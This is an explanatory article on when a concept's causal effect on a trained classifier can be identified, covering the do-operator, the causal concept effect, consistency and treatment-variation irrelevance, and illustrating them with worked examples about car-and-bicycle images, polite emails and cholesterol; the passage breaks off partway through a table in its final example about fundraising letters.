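# When a concept's effect on a classifier can be identified: well-defined interventions, ignorability and overlap

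## Background: what it means to identify a concept's effect on a classifier

A classifier is a function, usually a trained neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph or an email and returns a score for each of several labels. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and recognise, such as whether a photo contains a car or an email is polite. The effect of a concept on a classifier is the change in the classifier's output caused by setting the concept to one value rather than another while keeping the classifier fixed.

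Developers and auditors have practical reasons to measure a concept's effect on a classifier. A company that screens CVs with a language model would want to know whether an applicant's race changes the score. The maker of a bicycle detector would want to know whether it responds only to bicycles or also to the cars that tend to be next to them. Labelled inputs do not answer such questions directly, because concepts occur together. An effect is *identifiable* when the available data and some stated assumptions are consistent with only one value for it. The tools for deciding whether an effect is identifiable come from causal inference, a branch of statistics developed around medical and social data, and they need some adjustment for use with classifiers.

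### Potential outcomes and the do-operator

Each patient who could take a drug has two potential outcomes: Y(1), their health if they take it, and Y(0), their health if they don't. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over a group of patients. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) puts the outcomes in a table with one row per patient and one column per outcome, and any study can fill in only half of the table.

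Comparing the patients who took the drug with those who did not can give a badly wrong estimate of its effect, as a small simulation in the same book shows. The drug harms the 500 simulated patients on average, with an effect of about −0.5. When a "perfect doctor" who knows each patient's individual effect prescribes the drug only where it does no harm, the treated patients do 2.17 better than the untreated ones. When a doctor flips a coin for the same patients, the difference is −0.55, close to the truth. The perfect doctor's comparison is distorted by selection bias, meaning that the treated and untreated patients would have differed even if nobody had taken the drug. A coin flip removes this bias because it is independent of the potential outcomes.

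Structural causal models describe the same situation with equations, each giving a variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as surgery on the model. In the causal graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into X. Conditioning on X = x instead keeps the model intact and selects the cases in which X happened to equal x, along with whatever made X take that value. The average treatment effect is E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)], while the naive comparison of groups is E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0].

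### Concepts as causes of an image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, carried this machinery over to classifiers. They treat the concepts in a picture as the causes of its pixels. With concepts C₀ to Cₖ, each present (1) or absent (0), an image I and two independent noise terms, the model is:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε₁)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε₂)

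The function h determines which concepts occur together. The generative process g turns them into an image I, with ε₂ standing for everything the concept list leaves out. The classifier f maps the image to a score, f(I), so a concept can affect the score only through the image. An intervention do(C₀ = a) lets h run as usual, replaces C₀ with a, and passes the result to g. This assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which might fail when concepts are mutually exclusive.

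Their definition of the causal concept effect is the average treatment effect with a concept as the treatment and the classifier's score as the outcome:

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

A CaCE is incomplete without its subscript g, which specifies the process that generates the images. If g is the natural process behind street photographs, adding a car may also add shadows and reflections and hide part of the pavement. If g pastes one fixed cut-out of a car onto an existing photo, the result is cruder, and the same classifier may well score it differently. Both values are correct CaCEs for the same concept and classifier, but under different processes.

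In the examples below, "bicycle" is both a concept in the picture and a label that the classifier scores. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) insist on separating the predicted label from the true attribute. The image always causes the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to say that a photo causes a bicycle to be there. A concept effect concerns only the prediction, and it exists whether or not the classifier is accurate.

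As a non-causal baseline, Goyal and colleagues use the quantity that results from dropping the do-operators:

ConExp(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0]

This conditional difference is easy to compute. It is the classifier's average score on images labelled as having the concept minus its average score on images labelled as lacking it. The same kind of comparison misled the reader of the perfect doctor's results.

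### A worked example: cars and bicycles

Suppose that a bicycle classifier returns 0.9 for an image with a bicycle and 0.1 for an image without one, and adds 0.05 if there is a car in the picture. Half of all images contain a bicycle. Cars appear in 90% of the bicycle images and in 10% of the others. That gives four kinds of image:

| Image contains | Share of all images | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
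| bicycle and car | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| bicycle only | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| car only | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.45 | 0.10 |

These shares give a correlation of 0.8 between cars and bicycles, the figure in the example with which Goyal and colleagues introduce the problem.

Half of the images contain a car, and nine in ten of those also contain a bicycle. The mean score of images with a car is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87. One in ten images without a car contains a bicycle, so the mean score of images without a car is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.18. ConExp for "car" is 0.87 − 0.18 = 0.69.

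Now suppose we intervene with a process g that adds or removes a car and changes nothing else, so bicycles remain in half of the images. With a car in every image, the mean score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55. With no car in any image, it is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50. The CaCE is 0.05, which matches the classifier's rule.

The remaining 0.64 is selection bias. Even if every car were deleted, the images that used to have one would score 0.82 on average and the others 0.18, because bicycles are much more common in the first group. Someone who read 0.69 as the effect of cars would conclude that the classifier is mostly a car detector, when cars hardly affect its score. The same mistake can happen with a trained network. Using a synthetic dataset of coloured bars, Goyal and colleagues trained a network that ignored colour entirely, yet a widely used correlation-based explanation method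 gave colour the highest possible score.

### What is unknown when the classifier is known

In a medical study, the outcome function is unknown. Nobody can write down how a given patient's body turns a drug into a recovery, or observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2019), a tutorial built around a programme that encourages breastfeeding, focuses on average effects over well-defined populations because individual effects can never be observed.

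An auditor with access to a classifier can run it on any image, including one that no camera ever took, as often as needed. Given one photo of a street with a car and the same photo without the car, the individual effect is the difference between the classifier's two outputs. Unlike a patient's outcome under the treatment not given, the classifier's output on the second photo can be computed once that photo is available. The unknown is which inputs an intervention on the concept would produce, or in the notation above, the distribution of I under do(C₀ = 1) and under do(C₀ = 0). Bjøru and colleagues divide this unknown into a causal model of how the concepts influence one another and a mapping from concepts and leftover factors to the input.

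This is an advantage over medicine, though a smaller one than it looks. The calculation above used the exact scores and still arrived at 0.69, so knowing f exactly does not correct ConExp. An analyst also cannot hold the pixels constant while varying the concept, because the pixels depend on the concepts. And Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounding factors behind natural images, so analysts cannot use the standard statistical adjustments with confidence.

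Researchers have therefore tried to supply the missing inputs. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the noise level, had been different and everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts in total. The effect for a single pair is the classifier's output on the rewritten review minus its output on the original. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that a human rewrite only approximates what the real process behind the reviews would have produced. They instead specify the whole process, using equations for the concepts and a language model to write the text, then rerun it with one concept changed and all the random noise held fixed. Their counterfactual texts are exact, but only relative to the synthetic process they chose.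 Choosing between the two approaches means choosing g, and neither is certain to recover the natural g.

### Identification and estimation

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which is about how to learn from data, from identification analysis, which is about what can be learned from it. The survey *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) defines a causal effect as identifiable if the distribution of the observed data is compatible with exactly one value of the effect.

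In the car example, an auditor can't identify the effect of cars from the classifier's scores and a label for whether each image contains a car, without bicycle labels or a way to edit images. Even infinitely many images would determine only the distributions of scores with and without a car. Those distributions are consistent both with bicycles driving the scores while cars add 0.05, and with cars appearing at random and raising the score by 0.69 on average. If the auditor assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, and fills in each unseen score with the lowest or highest possible value, the effect of cars can be anywhere from −0.155 to 0.845, so even its sign is unknown.

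*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) uses the term *identified set* for the range of values compatible with both the data and the assumptions. An effect is identified in the strict sense when this set contains a single point. Whether it does always depends on the target, the kind of data and the assumptions. If the auditor gains bicycle labels or a way to produce edited images, the answer can change even though the classifier has not.

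Estimation is a separate problem, which arises because real datasets are finite. With 200 images the auditor's figure for ConExp will vary around 0.69, and with two million it will hardly vary at all. The extra images make the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate of the wrong quantity. Identification also does not guarantee that estimation will succeed. *What can be estimated?* (2019) argues that some identifiable quantities cannot be estimated reliably from data without knowing more about the causal functions than analysts usually assume.

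### Three assumptions

Three conditions are together enough to recover an average effect from observed data. C denotes the concept, Y the classifier's output and W the variables the analyst adjusts for.

- Consistency: Y = Y(c) whenever C = c, so the score of an image that has a car is the score that putting a car there would have given.
- Ignorability: {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ C | W, so among images alike in W, the presence of a car carries no further information about the potential scores.
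- Overlap: 0 < P(C = 1 | W = w) < 1 for every value w that occurs, so every kind of image turns up both with a car and without one.

The argument from these to an effect takes two steps, which *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) sets out for a study of students:

E[Y(1) | W = w] = E[Y(1) | C = 1, W = w] = E[Y | C = 1, W = w]

The first equality follows from ignorability and the second from consistency. Overlap guarantees that some images with that value of W have C = 1, so the average is defined. The same steps work for Y(0), and averaging the difference between the two conditional means over the distribution of W gives the average effect.

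How hard each condition is to satisfy depends on what counts as the treatment. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) intervenes on an internal representation of the concept, which the network computes from the image and through which every path to the output must pass. Ignorability given the image then holds by construction. However, the result describes an effect of that internal representation, and connecting it to cars in photographs requires a further argument.

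For concepts in the input itself, ignorability fails in the car example when the analyst leaves bicycles out of W, and in general no test on the observed data can confirm that it holds. Consistency is often a safe assumption in a drug trial with a standard pill, but it is harder to justify when a treatment can take different forms. Goetghebeur and colleagues note that "starting breastfeeding" can mean a few days or many months, exclusive or supplemented, with different results for the child's weight. "Put a car in the picture" is vaguer still, since nobody can do it without also choosing the car, its size and its position.

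## One concept, many realizations: when is the intervention well defined?

Consistency holds trivially for a full input x, because a classifier with fixed weights returns the same score f(x) however the input was produced. It is harder to satisfy for a concept, because many inputs share the same concept value. For example, a photo with a van across the foreground and a photo with a hatchback at the far kerb both contain a car, but the classifier may score them differently. Each concrete way of expressing a concept value is a *realization* of that value.

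Suppose a photo shows a bicycle mostly hidden behind a car, and a bicycle classifier scores it 0.30. Consistency, Y = Y(1), equates this 0.30 with the score that putting a car in the scene would have produced. But if the intervention parks cars at the kerb, the bicycle stays visible and the score would have been, say, 0.60. The 0.30 is the score for a car in front of the bicycle and need not hold for cars in general.

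VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, supply notation that separates the two issues. Their example is surgery that any of several surgeons might perform, with each surgeon a "version" of the treatment. In the terms used here, Y(c, r) is the score when the concept takes value c through realization r, and R is the realization that an input actually has. There are then two conditions:

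- Consistency: Y = Y(c, r) whenever C = c and R = r.
- Treatment-variation irrelevance: Y(c, r) = Y(c, r′) for any two realizations r and r′ of the same value c.

The first condition always holds for a deterministic classifier, since it only restates that f(x) equals f(x). The second is a substantive claim about the classifier and can be false. If it holds, Y(c) is defined without reference to r; otherwise, Y(c) has no single value until we specify how r is chosen.

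Some classifiers, such as language models that sample their answers, can give the same email different labels on different runs. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, a paper on the sources of variation in treatment effects, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) note that consistency can then mean equality in distribution instead of equality in value. The rest of this section uses single scores, which can stand for averages over runs.

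### A weighted average over realizations

An intervention on a concept has to pick a realization for every input it touches. Let q(r | c) be the probability that it realizes value c in the way r, and let X(c, r) be the resulting input. The mean score under the intervention is

E[Y | do(C = c)] = Σᵣ q(r | c) · E[f(X(c, r))]

where the expectation on the right runs over the photos being changed. If the choice of realization depends on the photo, the weights move inside the expectation and become q(r | c, U), with U standing for everything else about the scene. Either way the classifier supplies the scores and the intervention supplies the weights.

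The bicycle classifier in the earlier worked example was defined to add 0.05 for any car, so it satisfied treatment-variation irrelevance. Now suppose a different classifier gives street photos with a bicycle and no car a score of 0.60, and a car can be added to those photos in three ways. A car parked at the side leaves the score unchanged. A car in front of the bicycle lowers the score by 0.30, because the bicycle is hard to see. A car with a bicycle rack on its roof raises the score by 0.20, because racks and bicycles tend to occur together in the training photos.

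Three interventions could all go by the name "add a car":

| Intervention | Parked at the side (0) | Hiding the bicycle (−0.30) | Carrying a rack (+0.20) | Effect of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars as they occur on ordinary streets | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.01 |
| An editing tool that always pastes a car over the centre of the photo | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Cars as they occur at the start of a cycling trail | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.07 |

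The first row comes from 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.01, and the third from 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.30) + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.07. The effect is positive only when cars with racks are more than 1.5 times as common as cars that hide the bicycle.

Each figure is correct under its own generative process, which is the subscript g in Goyal and colleagues' definition. An auditor who reports "the effect of cars is −0.30" without describing the editing tool leaves out what determines the effect's size and sign. A developer might then retrain a detector that already works well on the photos it will receive.

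A concept's absence can also be realized in more than one way. Deleting a car from a photo means filling the space with something else, such as empty road, a hedge or a second bicycle. In the table, "no car" is a single condition because the original photos had no cars. An auditor who instead removes cars from photos needs a second set of weights, for the possible fillings.

### Obesity, cholesterol and the dispute over consistency

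Philosophers and epidemiologists encountered this problem well before anyone raised it for classifiers. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), imagine researchers who conclude from observational data that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets differ in how they change LDL and HDL, so trials of different diets get conflicting results.

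In their numerical version, total cholesterol is Medium when exactly one of HDL and LDL is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. Their other parameters imply an overall rate of 0.484 in the population, so setting total cholesterol to Medium could raise or lower the risk, depending on how it is done.

Their parameters also imply that people who happen to have Medium cholesterol get heart disease at a rate of about 0.61. About 73% of them have the harmful combination, with a rate of 0.8, and 27% have the protective one, with a rate of 0.1, so 0.61 is the weighted average. A randomized trial of a drug that produced the same combination in every patient would instead find a rate of either 0.8 or 0.1, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that the researchers could not tell from the trial how much the result depended on the drug. Similarly, the auditor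 whose tool always pastes the car in the same place cannot tell from the results how much they depend on that placement.

They also describe a case where the ambiguity doesn't matter. If both combinations give a heart disease risk of 0.3, the effect on heart disease of setting total cholesterol to Medium is *determinate*, even though there are two ways of doing it. But a second disease in the example depends on HDL alone, and its probability would be 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the combination, so the effect on that disease is indeterminate. Likewise, how a car appears might not affect a classifier's score for "street" but greatly affect its score for "bicycle". Treatment-variation irrelevance depends on both the concept and the output, so an auditor has to check it for every label.

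This kind of determinacy is fragile because it requires two separate probabilities to be equal, and Spirtes and Scheines note that the causal graph alone does not imply that they are. A trained network with millions of weights is unlikely to give exactly equal scores to two different photos of cars unless its output has saturated near 0 or 1, so for classifiers we can realistically hope only for approximate irrelevance.

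In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency, because diet, exercise, surgery and illness can all bring a person to the same body mass index but affect lifespan differently. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, answered them a decade later in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. By his account, Hernán and Taubman imply that obesity-related medical costs are undefined, and that researchers should attribute the harm to things people can manipulate, such as lifestyle or soda consumption. For a classifier, the equivalent advice would be to ask about the effect of cars parked in front of bicycles instead of the effect of "cars".

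Between those two papers, researchers debated whether consistency is an assumption or a theorem. Cole and Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, published short papers in 2009 that treated it as an assumption that hidden differences between versions can violate. VanderWeele named treatment-variation irrelevance and distinguished it from consistency proper. Pearl replied in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010) that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when different versions have side effects.

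It is a theorem in a structural model because, if C already equals 1, the intervention do(C = 1) changes no value in the model, so the outcome stays the same. In the image model of Goyal and colleagues, the noise term ε₂ and the other concepts determine which car appears and where. For a photo that already has a car, do(C₀ = 1) returns the same photo, and its score is Y(1) by construction.

Pearl's argument is correct but does not help an auditor much. His theorem covers an intervention in the model, where C changes and g stays fixed. An editing tool that pastes the same car over the centre of every photo replaces g. Whether the auditor's edit matches the model's do-operator is a factual question, and it is the one that worried the cautious side of the debate. Both approaches have to justify an assumption about the same problem, VanderWeele's that the versions are equal and Pearl's that g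 is accurate. An auditor can edit a photo directly, whereas nobody can directly set a person's weight, but the instruction for the edit is still ambiguous.

In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), Hernán and VanderWeele call such treatments, which have many possible implementations, compound treatments. Their example is "prevention of obesity". They also discuss the difficulty of using an effect estimated in one population to inform decisions in another. In the car example, suppose a team measured +0.01 on ordinary streets and then installed the detector at the start of a cycling trail. The +0.01 would be wrong there, although neither the classifier nor any single realization's effect had changed. If the team knew the separate effects of 0, −0.30 and +0.20, it could reweight them and get +0.07, which it could not do from the average alone.

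### Wording as a realization

Studying a concept in text requires an explicit rule for which documents count as expressing it. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call this rule a codebook function. It maps each document to a simpler value, such as whether a candidate's biography shows that the candidate is a lawyer. The rule could be a set of instructions for human coders, a search for words like "attorney" and "law school", or a trained model. Egami and colleagues write it as g, but this report uses κ because g already denotes the generative process. Unlike that process, κ starts from an input and returns a concept value. It maps many texts to the same value, so it cannot be inverted, and "set κ to 1" does not specify a particular text.

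Egami and colleagues stress that no single codebook is correct for all purposes, but they look for properties such as fidelity in the one chosen. Fidelity means that a reader who knows the label should not be surprised by the texts it covers. It also matters for interventions. If κ codes every biography containing the word "army" as "military service", then a biography saying that the candidate once sued the army is coded as military service too.

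A small hypothetical case shows how to test treatment-variation irrelevance when a classifier responds to wording. A classifier scores emails for the probability that they are scams, and the concept is politeness. The plain email, "Send the invoice by Friday", scores 0.30. Three edits would each count as polite to nearly any reader:

| Polite version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Please send the invoice by Friday." | 0.30 | 0 |
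| "Could you send the invoice by Friday? Thank you." | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| "Kindly send the invoice by Friday." | 0.55 | +0.25 |

Treatment-variation irrelevance fails because the scores differ by up to 0.33 between texts with the same concept value. If the auditor gives the three versions equal weight, politeness raises the scam score by about 0.06. If the auditor instead weights them by their use in the company's mail, and 80% of polite writers there use "please", 18% ask a question and 2% write "kindly", politeness lowers the score by about 0.01. The classifier is presumably responding to the word "kindly", which is common in scam emails.

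An auditor can run this test on ten versions of an email in a second. One pair of equally polite emails with different scores is enough to refute irrelevance, but agreement among all ten versions supports it only for those ten. The test is still useful when scores differ, because it can bound how much the weighting of realizations matters. If the scores of all listed realizations lie within δ₁ of each other when the concept is present and within δ₀ when it is absent, then changing the weights over those realizations can't move the estimated effect by more than δ₁ + δ₀.

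Egami and colleagues face the same condition in an experiment on human readers. A researcher gives each respondent one of perhaps 100 candidate biographies, some of which mention military service, and asks how favourably they view the candidate. Random assignment balances the respondents but cannot balance the texts, because the researcher assigns whole biographies rather than the concept alone. Egami and colleagues therefore need an extra assumption, which they call sufficiency, to interpret the difference in mean ratings as the effect of military service. Sufficiency requires that two biographies with the same codebook value get the same average rating across respondents, though an individual respondent may rate them differently.

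Their own counterexample is two biographies that both report military service, but one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. A codebook with a single entry for service gives both the same value, though respondents would surely react to them differently. One could add an entry for the manner of discharge, then another for combat experience, and so on.

Sufficiency becomes much stricter when a classifier replaces the respondents. With a thousand readers, one person's dislike of a phrase can cancel another's liking for it. With a single deterministic classifier, there is no variation among readers to average over, so sufficiency in its original form would require equal scores for every pair of biographies with the same codebook value, which is treatment-variation irrelevance again. An auditor can instead average over the surrounding text by inserting the same sentence about military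 service into many biographies. This may cancel quirks in how the classifier responds to particular combinations of sentence and biography, but it will not cancel a quirk in how it responds to the sentence itself.

Analysts also have to fix the codebook before they estimate anything. Egami and colleagues show that if the same documents are used both to discover the categories and to measure effects, one document's category can depend on which treatments the other documents received. They recommend developing the codebook on one part of the data, by default half, and using the rest once, for estimation. This leaves a smaller sample for each stage. An auditor who keeps redefining "polite" after seeing the scores is changing the intervention, and may end up with the definition that gives the most striking result.

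Some text concepts are hard to picture as interventions. Earlier work had asked how including a theorem affects a conference paper's chance of acceptance. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data*, object that "adding one theorem" has many versions, such as a theorem on an algorithm's convergence rate or one giving a lower bound on how hard the problem is. For a paper that only presents a dataset, they find it close to nonsensical to ask what would have happened with a theorem. Their essay concerns human readers and sets aside the explanation of models, but the same problem arises there. Someone auditing an automatic paper-scorer can paste a theorem into any manuscript, but the score will depend on whether the theorem is relevant, whether the abstract mentions it and whether its proof is sound, and "adding one theorem" doesn't specify any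 of these.

### What labelled data estimate when nobody records the realization

Most datasets label a photo as containing a car without recording where the car is or what it carries. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that, under suitable adjustment, the ordinary formula still identifies a causal effect without data on these versions. The formula compares mean outcomes within groups and then averages over the groups. The effect is the contrast between a world where everyone is treated, each with the version they would have received, and a world where no one is treated. Goetghebeur and colleagues express the same idea as a weaker consistency condition that applies to averages, and add that the causal reading is valid only where the mix of versions is the same as in the sample.

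VanderWeele and Hernán show that the analyst must adjust for more than usual, including anything that influences both whether a unit is treated and which version of the treatment it gets, even if that factor affects the outcome in no other way. For example, a patient's health plan might affect both the chance of surgery and the choice of surgeon. In photos, location can affect both whether a concept appears and which version of it appears.

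Suppose that half of the bicycle photos come from city streets and half from trail car parks, and that a photo without a car scores 0.60 in both places. Cars appear in 20% of the city photos, where they are always parked at the side and don't change the score. They appear in 80% of the trail photos, where they always have a rack and raise the score by 0.20. If every photo got the kind of car typical of its place, the average effect would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Comparing all photos with cars to all photos without them gives 0.16, because 80% of the photos with cars come from the trail. Comparing within each place and then averaging gives the correct 0.10. An analyst who checked only whether location changes the score of car-free photos would have found no difference and not adjusted for location.

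For many concepts, a writer first chooses the words and a coder then labels them, for example as polite or impolite. VanderWeele and Hernán treat this case separately because it also arises whenever a researcher cuts a continuous measure in two. In data on 229 older adults, they split a loneliness score at 35 and estimated that the lonelier group later scored 2.44 points higher on a scale of depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If the covariates remove all confounding, which VanderWeele and Hernán doubt, this estimates the result of a hypothetical trial. Among people with similar covariates, one arm would get loneliness levels drawn at random from those seen above 35, and the other would get levels drawn at random from those seen at or below 35. They concede that nobody could realistically carry out such a trial. An auditor could do so with text by drawing polite emails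 at random from the company's polite mail and comparing their scores with those of impolite emails drawn on similar matters.

Recent work has begun to measure how wrong the answer can be when versions of the treatment stay hidden. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, start from invented golf data in which 10% of players who putt on their second shot finish the hole in two strokes or fewer, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. Better players may putt more often, which is ordinary confounding. The position of the ball also matters, and Knaeble and colleagues treat it as a version of the treatment, along with less visible versions such as how the ball lies in the grass and how anxious the player is.

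Their parameter K measures the part of the error due to versions. For one unit, let r₁ and r₀ be its expected outcomes when treatment and control come about naturally, and r(1) and r(0) its expected outcomes when somebody imposes them. Then K is the average over units of

(r₁ − r(1)) − (r₀ − r(0))

and the effect of imposing the treatment equals the natural contrast minus K. In the car example, the natural street mix gives an average score of 0.61 with a car, the pasting tool gives 0.30, and the score without a car is 0.60 in both cases. So K is 0.61 − 0.30 = 0.31, and 0.01 − 0.31 returns the −0.30 that the tool produces.

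Knaeble and colleagues point out that K can differ from zero even in a large randomized trial, which removes ordinary confounding. In medicine, the value of K has to come from subject knowledge because researchers never see the imposed outcomes needed to compute it. An auditor who can produce the intended inputs can compute K, but by then already has the effect. K is more useful to someone who has only labelled photos and wants to know how far an intervention could depart from them. Knaeble and colleagues also note that hidden versions can affect the outcome without causing bias if they are unrelated to which treatment a unit receives.

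Bynum and colleagues studied variation in the outcome rather than the treatment. They found that averages over different sources of variation can differ in sign, even for a single randomized trial with a correctly specified model. The effects of the realizations in the car table differ in a similar way, so the sign alone is a weak summary of a concept's effect.

### Making the intervention well defined

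The most direct remedy is to name the generative process and report the effect under it. For CEBaB, crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews, and the wordings that occurred to them determined the weights over realizations. Naming the process gives the question a definite answer and lets another team repeat the procedure. But an effect measured with one editing tool or group of writers is weak evidence about the effect under another, unless the realizations have similar effects. A learned image generator is also a generative process, but it has its own problems, which a later section covers.

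A second remedy is to define the intervention as a random draw from a stated distribution of realizations. VanderWeele and Hernán use an example from research on exercise and heart disease, where the treatment was at least 30 minutes of exercise a day. One version of the intervention moves everyone who falls short to exactly 30 minutes. The other assigns them a duration drawn from people with similar characteristics who already exercise that much. The first corresponds to adding the smallest car that annotators would still label as a car, and the second to adding cars of the kinds that appear in similar photos. Someone still has to choose the distribution. Egami and colleagues leave the weights over a text's other features to the analyst, which makes the choice explicit but doesn't ensure that it is right. An average can also hide large effects, as the +0.01 on ordinary streets does by including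 one car in ten that cuts the score by 0.30.

Splitting "car" into three concepts, each with its own effect, avoids averaging. But VanderWeele and Hernán warn that each version may have few observations, and that datasets often do not record versions. They also defend the average, because a patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs to know how surgery turns out across the available surgeons. Similarly, a team about to install a detector on ordinary streets needs the average over the cars on those streets, while an engineer investigating why the detector misses bicycles needs the three effects separately.

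For text, Zhang and Zhang propose two changes to the question. The first is to study how a trait is perceived rather than the trait itself. An experimenter can change the gender icon beside a post and keep every word, instead of asking how the post would have read had its author been a man. This intervention is precise and easy to carry out, but it no longer covers any effect of gender on style or choice of topic. The second change is to treat a broad concept as a bundle of parts. Politeness might consist of sentiment and formality, with topic, authorship and length left as variables to adjust for. This gives an auditor something concrete to change, but it requires a theory of which parts belong in the bundle, and two reasonable theories of politeness can give different effects. The next section addresses what has to stay fixed while the parts change.

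When no one can defend a particular set of weights, the remaining option is to report the range of possible effects. For cars the range runs from −0.30 to +0.20, and for polite emails from −0.08 to +0.25. Spirtes and Scheines regard this full set of effects as the most informative answer available without further information. They also mention a Bayesian alternative, which puts probabilities on the underlying realizations, and the option of answering "can't tell". Reporting the range prevents anyone from choosing weights to get a convenient result. But the range depends on which realizations the auditor lists. Adding a realization can widen the range but never narrow it, so a short list can make a classifier look more stable than it is. Deliberately searching for the worst realization can make the classifier look less stable than it is, because the search tends to end at pictures of cars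 that no camera would take.

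## What stays fixed when a concept changes

Specifying how a car is added to a photo doesn't determine what happens to the rest of the photo. Goyal and colleagues' model relies on atomic interventions, which change one concept and leave the others as they were. Concepts can be related in ways that make such interventions impossible, and the remedy depends on how they are related.

### Concepts that cannot change alone

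Goyal and colleagues give the example of mutually exclusive concepts. Suppose the concept list for street photos includes "day" and "night", each either present or absent. "Night" cannot be added to a daytime photo while "day" stays present, because no photo can be both. Merging the two into one concept, time of day, with several possible values solves this problem. Goyal and colleagues define the CaCE of such a concept for a pair of values instead of for presence and absence.

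If a pedestrian detector scores a scene 0.80 by day, 0.70 at dusk and 0.40 at night, the effect of night is −0.40 relative to day and −0.30 relative to dusk. The effect is undefined until we specify which condition night replaces. Goyal and colleagues also propose averaging over all the alternatives, but their average gives dusk and day equal weight, even if dusk photos are rare.

Merging does not help when one concept consists partly of others. Zhang and Zhang suggest studying how mathematically rigorous a paper seems to its readers. That impression depends partly on the number of theorems, the flow of the paper and its references to theory papers. If an analyst holds all such components fixed, there is no rigour left to vary. Holding only some of them fixed gives the effect of the rest, which may be a small part of what "rigour" means. Zhang and Zhang expect that some features will not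 clearly belong to either the concept or its surroundings, and recommend saying so.

One concept can also cause another. Suppose a classifier scores portraits for the label "retired". The score starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.15 if the face is old and by 0.30 if the hair is grey. Grey hair occurs in 80% of old people and 10% of young ones, and age is the only reason for the difference. If we make the people in the portraits older and let their hair turn grey as often as it normally does, the score rises on average by 0.15 + 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.36. If we make them older but keep their hair as it was, it rises by 0.15. The model of Goyal and colleagues gives 0.15, because it changes the value of "old" only after hair colour is set.

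An intervention on a concept leaves the causes of that concept unchanged, and the analyst chooses only whether to hold its consequences fixed. Dyeing somebody's hair grey doesn't make them older, so age stays fixed and the effect of grey hair is 0.30.

Social scientists know this choice from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a running example in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. If each applicant's choice of department can change with their sex, we get the total effect of sex on admission. If we instead imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department, and compare applications marked "male" with applications marked "female", we get a *controlled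 direct effect*, which holds department fixed just as hair colour was held fixed in the portraits.

### Isolated and natural effects

The problem is worse in text, because almost every feature of a text is correlated with others. Victoria Lin, Louis-Philippe Morency and Eli Ben-Michael have defined two effects that differ in how they treat these correlated features. Their definitions average the responses of human readers; here the classifier's score f replaces those responses. Let C be the concept, U everything else in the text, and f(c, U) the score of a text with concept value c and remainder U.

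The *natural effect*, from Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, gives each value of the concept its usual company:

natural effect = E[f(1, U)] with U drawn from P(U | C = 1) − E[f(0, U)] with U drawn from P(U | C = 0)

The *isolated effect*, from Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, draws the remainder from one target distribution P\* for both values:

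isolated effect = E[f(1, U) − f(0, U)] with U drawn from P\*

In an invented example, a charity uses a classifier to predict whether a fundraising letter will persuade its readers. The concept is optimism, and the only other feature that matters is whether the letter expresses positive emotion.

| Letter | Share of all letters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| optimistic, positive emotion | 0.45 | 0.80 |
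| optimistic, no positive emotion | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| not optimistic, positive emotion | 0.15 | 0.60 |
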